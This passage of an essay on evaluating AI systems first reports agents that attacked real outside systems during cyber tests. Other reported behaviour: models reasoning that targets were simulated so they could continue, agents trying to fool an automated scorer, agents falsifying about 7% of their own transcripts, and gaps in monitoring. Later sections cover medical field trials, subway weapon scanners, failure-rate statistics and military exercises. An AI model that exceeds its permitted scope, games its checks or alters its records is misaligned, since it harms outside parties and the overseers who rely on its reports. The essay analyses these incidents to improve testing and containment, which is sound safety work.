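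Neither count gives a rate for ordinary use. Both concern *f* in the earlier formula, the failure rate under one unusual condition, in which a model has instructions to hack, no cyber safeguards and a live connection, and often faces a task it can't complete. Neither measures *p*, the share of ordinary sessions that meet this condition. Safeguards would also lower *f*. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports tests, run after the incident, of how readily a model compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Anthropic found that the filters on its released models would have blocked its three main incidents almost at once, partly because the prompts explicitly described a hacking exercise.

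The number of incidents also overstates how many separate things went wrong. TechRadar, citing CNBC, quotes a statement from an Irregular spokesperson that the Google case was the same issue as those already reported. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore describes a problem in the evaluation supply chain, not independent failures of four models. This is right about how the models got online, and the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases shouldn't count as three independent failures of containment. But it doesn't explain what the models did next, since agents at AISI and OpenAI also targeted outsiders after reaching the internet by other routes.

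But there may be incidents that nobody has found or disclosed. When Anthropic published its July report, it had reached two of the three organisations involved, and neither had noticed the intrusions. Anthropic itself only began looking after OpenAI's disclosure. Google disclosed its case after The Wall Street Journal asked about it, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*. Google's reason for not disclosing it earlier was that the model had done no harm and had stopped each time.

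### From operational failure to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the match between a model's conduct and its developers' intentions. The models had been told in their prompts that there was no internet, so mistaking real systems for simulated ones was arguably excusable. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped without being told to.

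A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two alignment problems to the operational one, and the September assessment made them its main findings. The assessment calls them biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. Anthropic also conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It still thinks none of the incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly sealed.

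A mistaken belief does not explain what some of the agents did. Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that it had reached a real website with real users. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents realised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope and unethical. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack soon joined in anyway, largely because they expected the results to help the other agents.

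Mythos 5 is a harder case because it kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic showed the responses it had received from outside systems, one at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled such evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. Anthropic treats this gap as a sign of bias. But we would expect some gap even from an unbiased reader, because the original prompt had ruled out internet access and the fresh copies saw each response without that context. The comparison therefore can't distinguish biased reasoning from misplaced trust in the prompt.

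### Reruns with edited evidence

Anthropic's reruns come closer to separating the two. The researchers cut off a transcript shortly before a harmful action, edited the evidence in it and let the model continue. If a model had attacked only because it thought the target was fake, signs that the target was real should have stopped it.

| What the researchers added | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real company |
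|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| Registration record of a years-old business | 67% |
| Notice on the company's system forbidding access | 23% |
| Note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

As Anthropic had expected, the registration record made almost no difference, because Opus 4.7 had already accepted that the company was real, but signs that the access was unauthorised had a large effect. Even in the 23% of reruns where the model ignored the notice, it nearly always just read pages or data. When the researchers asked Opus 4.7 whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time. When they then asked who had given that authorisation, it conceded every time that its actions weren't permitted. Unprompted, its reasoning questioned ownership or permission in only 1.5% of reruns.

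With Mythos 5, the researchers edited the transcript at the point where the model was about to commit to the PyPI upload. When the transcript contained signs of a real system, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test stayed at about 45%. This is the strongest evidence against the July explanation, because the model's behaviour hardly changed when its stated belief did.

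When the researchers added a line stating that the system was on the public internet, Mythos 5 gave up its original plan every time, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The model apparently had to be nearly certain that it would cause harm before it stopped, whereas a careful human tester would want to be nearly certain of causing no harm before continuing.

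A reminder to stay within the task's scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the model's next turn, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's recent activity outweighs an instruction. If so, momentum has plenty of time to build up in runs that last many hours.

The research model's decision to stop turned out to be weaker evidence than it had seemed in July. When Anthropic reran the transcript from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the chance of stopping within 100 actions would be 1 − 0.945<sup>10</sup>, or about 43%. If the stretches aren't independent, the model might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth. The same caution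 applies to Google's report that Gemini stopped three times out of three.

Reruns of one test suggest that test design contributed to the problem. In the original run, the research model searched for other targets after its own was automatically shut down. When Anthropic's researchers gave it an explicit way to end a broken task without penalty, it did so in every rerun within four turns of finding its target offline.

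These experiments have limits. In the longer reruns, another Claude model made up the responses from outside systems, and language models graded most of the results. The transcripts already contained a good deal of bad behaviour, which may have encouraged more. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than the absolute rates, which seems reasonable because a grader's errors should affect both sides of a comparison roughly equally.

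### The replica and its flaw

To see how models behave from the start of such a task, Anthropic built a simulated capture-the-flag task whose only solution lay outside the permitted scope. It counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 did so 82% of the time, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The difference between the two newer models could easily be due to chance.

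Both look much safer than Mythos 5, but no safer than the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which scored 21% and 22%. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs, so a low score in the replica is weak assurance that a model won't attack real systems.

The replica is flawed because a model that calls it a simulation is right. The model might reach that conclusion through biased reasoning, or because it noticed that messages supposedly from people read as if a machine had written them, which was true. During the real incidents, the conclusion was wrong, and Anthropic could compare it with the evidence the model had seen. In the replica, Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but decided that anyone it met there was a bot or an actor. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did severe harm only after stating that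 the environment was simulated.

For these two newer models, the harm rate is therefore the product of two quantities:

$$h = c \times g$$

Here *c* is the share of runs in which the model calls the environment simulated, and *g* is the share of those runs in which it then does severe harm. Suppose *c* is 60% and *g* is 50%, so *h* is 30%. A more convincing replica might lower *c* to 20%, and *h* would fall to 10% even though the model had not changed. Anthropic found that *c* and *g* were both lower for the newer models than for Mythos 5. The lower *g* is the more useful finding, because a model that behaves well even when it thinks it is in a simulation does less damage if the system is real.

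The rates are probably also too high because an automated auditor ran the scenarios and tried to draw out bad behaviour, which a fixed environment wouldn't do.

Anthropic also placed the newer models in the original transcripts, where the evidence had come from real systems. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed to the PyPI upload, Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of reruns, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Opus 5 in all of them. But at the point where the research model had started attacking its neighbours, Opus 5 almost never held back. This method avoids the replica's flaw, but it makes each model take over partway through another's work, and it covered only the next turn. The results suggest that the improvement is real but depends on the situation.

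Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but its own results give some reason for doubt. In simulated programming and data tasks that no model could finish without probing or crossing the boundary of its test environment, Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross it in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Ordinary users do sometimes set impossible tasks, though testing a boundary is much less serious than attacking a company.

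### Why the audits missed it

Anthropic had seen milder forms of both problems before release and described them in earlier system cards. But it had never tested a cyber exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real and had no solution within its scope. The real runs were also long, at roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work each. Anthropic is now extending its audits to runs of thousands of turns, impossible tasks and groups of agents.

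The audits also did not settle which of two versions of Mythos 5 to release. Anthropic had trained one version on tasks that reward a model for accepting a legitimate obstacle, and the other without those tasks. The version trained without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, so it gave Anthropic little reason to reject that version. Employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now says leaving out those tasks was a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour.

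Monitoring also had gaps. Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, and only afterwards. One of its monitors, later run on the Mythos 5 transcript, flagged about 1% of the actions because the model's written reasoning led it to judge that nothing real was at stake. Without that reasoning, it flagged about half. A classifier from Anthropic's coding product would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Newer monitors that can halt a run caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic built them after the incidents, so this result doesn't show how they would handle a different kind of failure.

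In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but OpenAI didn't act on this warning in time. The people who handled an outage in early July didn't grasp the significance of what the team had seen, and the cyber tests resumed. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, though this judgement is again made with hindsight.

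### What outside investigators found

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI. In July OpenAI had said the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions, but the investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it, usually because their tasks were impossible. OpenAI's figures fit this explanation. Its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those 198 included 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI's version did not, so the attack gained them nothing.

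The investigators also found that agents had falsified parts of their own records in roughly 7% of the transcripts examined. The changes were small, but transcripts are the main source of information about these incidents, so evaluators may need a separate record that the agents can't access. The investigation mostly covered one week in July and left out the earlier training runs and the later attack on OpenAI's own network.

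METR also agreed to investigate Anthropic's incidents, with access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period in question. It doesn't appear to have published any findings by early December. Its November report on Anthropic covers using AI to speed up research and is separate from the investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Until METR publishes its findings, the account of biased reasoning is based mainly on Anthropic's own analysis, although the company has released the Mythos 5 transcript for others to study.

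### New rules for testers

Anthropic paused external cyber tests of unreleased models and resumed them under new rules. Testers must now isolate the environment by default, verify the isolation before each evaluation, confirm that the task can be solved and monitor runs as they happen. Prompts must list what is in and out of scope and phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than statements of fact. If a prompt wrongly says there is no internet, a model that finds a connection has reason to think it is fake. An instruction not to use the internet still applies when the environment is misconfigured.

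AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access and is building monitors that can block an action during a run. OpenAI requires monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning in all tests that give them tools. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst of them. US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta with concerns about its containment, its anomaly detection and how it authorises tests with weaker guardrails.

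These rules make tests safer but less like real use. AISI had allowed internet access to make its test environment more realistic. Clear limits and solvable tasks also remove the conditions under which the models misbehaved, but users will still give agents vague permissions and impossible tasks. Anthropic has therefore added a deliberately misconfigured, unsolvable capture-the-flag task to its pre-release tests. That task runs in a simulation, so its results will depend on how often models recognise that it is simulated.

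## Field trials with ordinary users

Field trials usually run with the normal safeguards on and nobody attacking the system. They can reveal what goes wrong in everyday use, such as when a user leaves out information, the room is dark or the connection is slow. The most careful trials come from medicine, though they are rare even there. HealthDay (2026) reports that only three of 1,357 AI medical devices authorised in the United States have been evaluated for clinical effectiveness.

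### From silent running to randomised trials

The most cautious design is silent running, also called shadow mode, in which the system works on live cases but the people making the decisions don't see its output. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for silent trials in pathology, cites a review that found 75 silent evaluations of medical AI in 16 countries. Silent running can show how often a system is right on current cases, whether the data it needs arrive, and whether its answers would come in time to be useful.

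Even then, the correct answer may be in doubt. In *The silent trial*, researchers tested a model for detecting obstructed kidneys in ultrasound images. They counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient had surgery, but the decision to operate depended partly on the patient's wishes and the surgeon's judgement.

In one variant, users consult the system only after making their own decisions, so its advice cannot influence them. Five nurses and five junior doctors at Singapore General Hospital did this in *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) and recorded whether the chatbot's advice matched their decisions. This shows how staff phrase their questions, but not whether they would follow a wrong answer.

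Silent trials work better for systems that give an opinion than for agents that act. If the email assistant proposes a meeting to a client, its next step depends on the client's reply. In a silent trial nobody sends the proposal, so testers get no reply and can check only the first step.

Testing the rest requires a staged release, in which a few users get the system first and others follow if the results are good. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends silent running for high-risk uses. For features that directly influence what users do, it recommends limited releases with stopping criteria set in advance. A team that sets the criteria later may be tempted to explain away a bad result.

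| Design | Who acts on the output | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Nobody | Accuracy on live cases, missing data, delays | How people respond |
| Staged release | A few users, then more | Whether serious failures appear at each scale | Whether the system caused a change |
| Observation on site | Users, with researchers watching | Why something goes wrong | How common it is elsewhere |
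| Randomised trial | Users picked by chance | The average effect of having the system | Rare harms, unless the trial is huge |

### Patients, chatbots and simulated patients

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, written as if the participant were the patient. They then chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Some participants consulted one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and health websites.

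The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and later repeated the experiment with a language model playing each patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs. If about a third of the chatbot users named one, then about 47% of the control group did.

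The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. First, people often told the model too little. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the relevant information, and in 9 of those the user never mentioned further symptoms. Second, although the models suggested a relevant condition in about 69% of all conversations, many participants left it out of their answers. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally named, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

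Scoring may account for part of the gap between the models and the participants. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, which favored longer lists, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The scoring doesn't explain why the control group, which was scored the same way, did better.

A red team working through the chat window could have found some of these failures. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A tester who sent many versions of the same complaint would probably have noticed the inconsistency. But a tester who knows the diagnosis would recognise the right suggestion, and so would miss that patients overlook it.

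Simulated patients didn't reveal this problem either. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, they chose the right course of action either every time or never, whereas real people varied. When simulated patients chose correctly 10 percentage points more often in one scenario than in another, real people did so only 2 to 3 points more often. The two groups' results on naming conditions were unrelated. Exam questions were no better as a guide. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right.

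Simulated patients are still useful for finding what can go wrong. *SIM-UT* (2026) reports on more than 5,000 turns of simulated conversation with medical chatbots built on ChatGPT, Claude and MedGemma. The chatbots recognised emergencies such as suspected meningitis in a child, then backed down when the simulated user played down the symptoms without adding new facts. A red team could have found this too. How often it would happen in practice depends on how often real patients play down their symptoms, which a simulation can't measure.

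Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so the percentages are for models that newer ones have since replaced. Newer models may ask better questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) tests how well models do this and argues that most medical benchmarks don't measure it, because they present cases that someone has already organized. But better benchmark scores would not show that patients had stopped leaving out information.

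### Dark rooms and slow connections

Bean's participants were at home and well. An earlier study looked at an AI system in working clinics, where the surroundings caused as much trouble as the conversation did in Bean's study. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics in Thailand who were using a Google system to check photographs of diabetic patients' eyes for signs of disease. Specialists could take up to ten weeks to return a result. The system could return one in under ten minutes, and it was over 90% accurate in the laboratory.

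According to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, an article in MIT Technology Review, the system rejected more than a fifth of the images as too poor to grade. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad light. If a system rejects a fifth of the images and is right about 90% of the rest, it gives a correct answer for only 72% of all images. Even an accurate laboratory figure can therefore be a poor guide to how many patients get a result.

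The system also had to send each image over the internet, which took 60 to 90 seconds, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in the first two hours of a day, although people had been waiting since 6 a.m.

A red team could have uploaded dark photographs and seen the system reject them. It would not have known that a fifth of real photographs would be poor enough to be rejected, or that a rejection meant a trip to another clinic on another day, which some patients could hardly afford. It would also have missed the slow connections if it worked from an office with fast internet. Because the system rejected poor photographs deliberately, as a safety measure, a red team might well have counted the rejections as a success.

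### A second opinion in Nairobi

AI Consult, a tool used by the Kenyan clinic network Penda Health, is one of the few systems that researchers have studied with all four designs. Most patients at Penda see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and an internship. As an officer fills in a patient's record, a language model checks the entries and shows green for no concern, yellow for advice or red for a serious problem. The officer must acknowledge a red alert but may ignore its advice. AI Consult is therefore not an agent, and its mistakes can affect patients only through the officer's decisions.

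*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. The tool ran silently for the other half, so Penda could see which alerts they would have received. Staff also watched clinicians at work in every clinic and found that when many people used the tool at once, its answers came too late to be useful. Testing before release had missed this fault. Engineers rebuilt the software, and the average response time fell to under three seconds.

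Through silent running, Penda also found that clinicians were often not acting on the alerts, although its reviewers judged most of them sound. In the first month, visits ended with a red alert unresolved only slightly less often among clinicians who saw the alerts than among those who didn't. This rate fell substantially after Penda began coaching its staff and showing them how they compared with colleagues.

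A red team working through the interface would probably have missed both failures. A load test, which sends many requests at once, could have revealed the delay, but no test of the software could have shown that busy clinicians would not use good advice.

Doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the tool then reviewed a sample of records from almost 40,000 visits. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult. But they judged the care from the written record, and a tool that prompts people to write fuller notes can make care look better than it was. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

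In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a later randomised trial of patient outcomes. It enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose officer had the AI tool and 2.0% of the others. However, the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. One supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group, while another supplied 90 and 585. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher.

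The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely, but it was too small to confirm or rule out a modest one, because Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failures. The notes again improved, which suggests that measuring the quality of notes is a poor substitute for measuring patients' health, at least over two weeks.

An expert panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It rated about 92% of the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. But clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, and the panel considered their decision about whether to follow it unjustified in 71.6%.

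### Weapons scanners in the subway

Security products are hard to test in the field because a trial may include almost none of the events they are meant to catch. In 2024, New York police tested Evolv's AI weapons scanners at 20 subway stations over 30 days. Insurance Journal's *AI Weapons Scanners in NYC Subway Found Zero Guns in Month Test* (2024) reports 2,749 scans, 118 false alarms and no guns.

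The false-alarm rate of 4.29% is the most useful result because it comes from real passengers and their bags. If one passenger in 10,000 carried a gun and the scanner caught every one, 10,000 scans would produce one correct alarm and about 429 false ones. Officers who search hundreds of harmless people for every gun may stop taking alarms seriously.

The trial can't show how many guns the scanner misses, because nobody knows whether any passed through. The Legal Aid Society called the results "objectively a failure" (Stars and Stripes, 2024), but finding no guns doesn't support that verdict on its own, since there may have been none to find. People carrying guns could also have refused the search and left, and the police didn't publish the number of refusals.

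A laboratory can measure misses, because testers know which bags contain a weapon. The results help only buyers who see them in full. IPVM, which researches security equipment, accuses Evolv and the testing centre NCS⁴ of publishing a misleading summary that left out a limit on what the scanner detects. Few field results are public, also. Police refused to release the results of an earlier trial at City Hall when Hell Gate, a New York news site, asked for them.

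A red team that tested only the scanner's software would not have found either error rate. Testers need physical test weapons to measure how often the scanner misses a weapon, and ordinary passengers carrying their own belongings to measure how often it raises a false alarm.

### How many clean sessions are enough

A trial that finds no failures still leaves a range of possible failure rates. Suppose each session fails with probability *p* and the sessions are independent. The chance that all *n* sessions go well is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a completely clean trial would have only a 5% chance:

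$$(1-p)^n = 0.05$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

$$n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$$

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 300 clean sessions, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. To rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000, testers need about 300,000 clean sessions. In the subway trial, 2,749 scans found no guns, so by the same rule, the share of scans that would find one is probably below about 1 in 900.

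A small sample with no failures can be falsely reassuring. Before the Kenyan trials, Penda reviewed 100 cases handled by an earlier version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice in the 99 that had enough information to rate. That result is compatible with unsafe advice in up to 3% of cases. The later panel's figure of about 4% doesn't contradict it, because the panel reviewed only red alerts from a newer version.

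The rule also assumes independent sessions, but patients of the same clinician resemble one another, so Agweyu and colleagues counted every 1.5 patients as one independent patient when planning their trial. Reviewers attributed no serious harm to AI Consult among the 4,693 patients in the AI group. If the same allowance applies to serious harms, those patients count as about 3,100 independent patients, and the upper bound is roughly 1 in 1,000. Penda's clinics see over 1,000 patients a day, so the trial is too small to rule out one serious harm a day from the tool, though the true number may be zero.

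Harms that also occur without AI are even harder to rule out. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went to hospital. A tool that caused a few deaths and prevented a few others would produce similar totals. Agweyu and colleagues report an estimate that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients, and they decided not to extend the trial.

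### No attackers, no evidence about attacks

A longer trial lowers the bound on ordinary failures but not on failures under attack, because the *n* in the formula must count only sessions of the relevant kind. If none of 300,000 sessions included an attack, *n* is zero for attacks and the trial sets no bound on failures under attack.

A few real attacks might reach the trial by chance. If one session in 10,000 included an attack, 300,000 sessions without a failure would include about 30 attacked ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate under attack would be about 10%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 3 million such sessions, and it would still apply only to the methods those attackers used. Attackers also have little to gain from a small trial, so they may wait until millions of people have the product.

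Testers can solve part of this problem by planting attacks. They could send hidden instructions to the email assistants of office workers who had agreed to take part, and fill the accounts with dummy documents that would be harmless if leaked. They would learn more about attacks from three hundred planted ones than from any number of sessions without an attack. They would also see whether people notice a strange request for approval or just click through it, which ordinary red-teaming doesn't show. The results would still apply only to the attacks the testers chose.

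### Consent and harm

Field trials find failures by exposing people to them. Bean and colleagues limited the risk by using invented cases, with ethics committee approval and informed consent. This made the study less realistic, because participants did not feel the fear or urgency of a person who might be seriously ill. The researchers recommend moving to more realistic conditions only after chatbots succeed with invented cases.

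The Kenyan trial involved real patients, so researchers obtained written consent from patients and clinical officers. An independent safety board reviewed the results after the first 1,000 participants and could recommend stopping. The researchers excluded patients who needed emergency treatment or were too impaired to consent. These protections are sensible, but the exclusions remove some of the people for whom a mistake would be most dangerous, so a good result doesn't apply to them.

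Some trials don't require separate consent. Penda's earlier study relied on a general consent form that patients sign, and an ethics committee accepted this because the data were routine and the research didn't change patients' care. The Singapore hospital classed its chatbot trial as quality assessment and decided that it needed no ethics approval. Skipping ethics approval is easier to defend when staff decide before seeing the chatbot's answers than when the answers can affect treatment.

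Silent running also raises ethical problems. Penda's tool recorded red alerts that the patients' clinicians couldn't see. A fair defence is that these patients received the usual care and nobody yet knew whether the alerts would help. That defence is weaker if researchers read an alert about a dangerous prescription while there is still time to change it. A protocol should therefore specify in advance who reads the records, how soon, and when they must step in.

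Researchers can also change a trial once they see that it is hurting people. In Thailand, the team at first sent every patient with an ungradable photograph to a specialist. It then had specialists review those photographs and the patients' records first, which spared some patients an unnecessary journey and a day off work (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

In a staged release, counting the sessions completed without a failure can help limit harm by guiding how large to make the next stage. After *n* sessions without a failure, the next *m* sessions could produce up to about 3*m*/*n* failures on average. A stage ten times as large as the last could therefore produce up to about 30 failures, while one of the same size could produce up to about 3. Growing slowly takes longer, but when a failure could injure somebody, it keeps the number of people at risk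 closer to what the evidence supports.

Consent is harder to arrange for people who never chose to use the system. In a trial of the email assistant, it would read messages from every client and colleague who writes to a participant, and it might send any of them a mistaken reply. Testers could restrict the trial to mail within a group that had agreed to take part, but this would exclude messages from strangers, which is how most attackers would reach the assistant.

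## Military exercises and operational tests

Military exercises can include attackers, which most field trials lack. An opposing force jams radios and searches for the other side's command posts, and participants know that someone is trying to beat them. But armed forces also hold exercises to train soldiers, try out ideas and show equipment to buyers, and these purposes can interfere with testing.

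### Developmental tests, exercises and operational tests

In a developmental test, engineers check whether a system meets its specification. They control the conditions and can stop to make repairs. In an independent operational test, which usually comes later, evaluators from outside the development programme give a nearly finished system to ordinary troops and judge whether a unit can do its job with it. An exercise may have features of both.

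| Test | Who runs it | Who operates the system | Main question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developmental test | Developer or programme office | Engineers or trained testers | Does it meet the specification? |
| Exercise | Military commanders | Troops facing an opposing force | What goes wrong when everything runs together? |
| Independent operational test | Evaluators outside the programme | Ordinary troops | Can a unit fight with it? |

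In an exercise, heat, dust, hills and tiredness affect several parts of a system at once. Suppose a drone, its radio and the unit's satellite terminal each work on 95% of missions in mild weather and 70% in desert heat. If they fail independently at any given temperature, all three work on about 86% of missions in mild weather but only 34% in the desert. An engineer who tested each part separately in a cool laboratory would not see this drop.

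Some problems appear only when many machines share the same equipment. Hoodline's *Starlink snafu leaves Navy drones dead in the water off California coast* (2026), citing Navy documents seen by Reuters, reports that US Navy trials in April 2025 strained the Starlink satellite network because coordinating several unmanned vehicles used so much data. A trial with one boat would probably have missed this. In an exercise that August, a Starlink outage cut the link to several boats and drones and halted the test.

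### Ten days in the Mojave Desert

The US Army held Project Convergence Capstone 6 at Fort Irwin, California, from 20 to 29 July 2026. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise*, nearly 10,000 troops from the United States and four allied countries tried more than 90 technologies, military formations and concepts. The main one was Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network of radios, satellite links, shared data and apps, some of which use AI. It is meant to help commanders decide faster. The 4th Infantry Division used it against the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment, which plays the enemy at Fort Irwin.

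The division kept company staff out of the training area, so soldiers had to solve problems themselves, as they would in war. Evaluators from the Army Test and Evaluation Command, which is independent of the developers, collected soldiers' complaints and compared them with the system's logs to find the causes, according to DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026).

Even an exercise with 10,000 troops produces less network traffic than a large war. *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) describes how a team of over 100 people added computer-generated units on both sides. Messages from these units increased the load on the real network, and the team could adjust the message volume. The exercise therefore combined live testing with simulation, and its environment fidelity was higher for heat and terrain than for the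 simulated units.

### Heat, batteries and lost links

*Wet tees on Starlink* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that some of the Starlink terminals overheated and passed less data, so soldiers cooled them by laying wet T-shirts over the antennas. Brigadier General Shane Taylor, who manages the Army's command network programmes, argued for trying such fixes before paying four times as much for specially built equipment. Wet T-shirts are a sensible fix for a terminal parked next to a vehicle with spare water, but they would not help a drone in the air.

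Heat had also caused trouble at the first Project Convergence, in the Arizona desert. Breaking Defense (2020) reported that tyres on Gray Eagle drones were exploding on the ramp and that some staff worked 20 hours a day to make the Army's systems exchange data. Desert heat was a known problem by 2026, so the useful findings were about which equipment failed and what soldiers could do about it.

A soldier told DefenseScoop that Anduril's Bolt-M, a small drone that can carry an explosive, overheated if it stayed in the air too long while searching for targets. Anduril acknowledged the problem and said it was working on the hardware, software and operating procedures. The company lists a range of more than 12 miles, but the soldier had flown the drone less than half that far.

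The short flights don't show that the advertised range is wrong. Units had limited time in the shared airspace, so they often chose several short flights over one long one. High ridges and competing radio signals also limited how far some drones could go. A developmental test could separate these causes by flying the same drone on a cool day over flat ground, then changing one condition at a time.

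Even working batteries were a problem because scouts had to carry them. On their first day, scouts tried to carry a Neros Archer drone, its case and 11 batteries to an observation post, and the climb exhausted them. After that they took two batteries. A laboratory can measure how long a battery lasts, but the scouts' flying time also depended on how many batteries they could carry uphill with their weapons and water.

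When a drone lost its connection, soldiers sometimes moved its antenna to higher ground, although one scout said this could expose their position. The opposing force's jammers also disrupted the video feed until operators flew the drone higher. The crew's response was part of the result in both cases, so counting lost links alone would be a poor measure of how well the drone and its crew worked together.

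Some of the drones could track a target or fly home after losing their link, but soldiers told DefenseScoop that they identified targets from the video themselves and decided which to strike. The military required Anduril to build the Bolt-M so that a person takes part in every AI-enabled decision. The exercise therefore provides little evidence of how well AI would choose targets on its own.

It's also unclear how much of the network the drones tested. Anduril said the Bolt-M was connected to NGC2, but every soldier DefenseScoop asked said the drones weren't connected or that they didn't know. If the drones weren't connected, even a perfect performance wouldn't have shown that their data reached a commander.

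Keeping the companies away made some failures hard to explain. An operator said that Teledyne's Rogue 1 drone took up to ten minutes to assemble and had a 30-second delay. A company spokesman questioned both claims and said the operators had received very little training. Even if so, soldiers in a real war may also have little training on new equipment. Evaluators could check whether lack of training explained the problems by timing the same crew again after a week of practice.

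### Better command software

Officers were more positive about the software. Major General Patrick Ellis, who commands the 4th Infantry Division, told reporters that what worked best was a shared view of where his soldiers were and where they believed the enemy was (Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026)). Soldiers also found the location tracking and certain apps that use AI useful. But connections failed fairly often, and some apps didn't show all the data soldiers needed, according to DefenseScoop's *‘Ready, but not done’* (2026).

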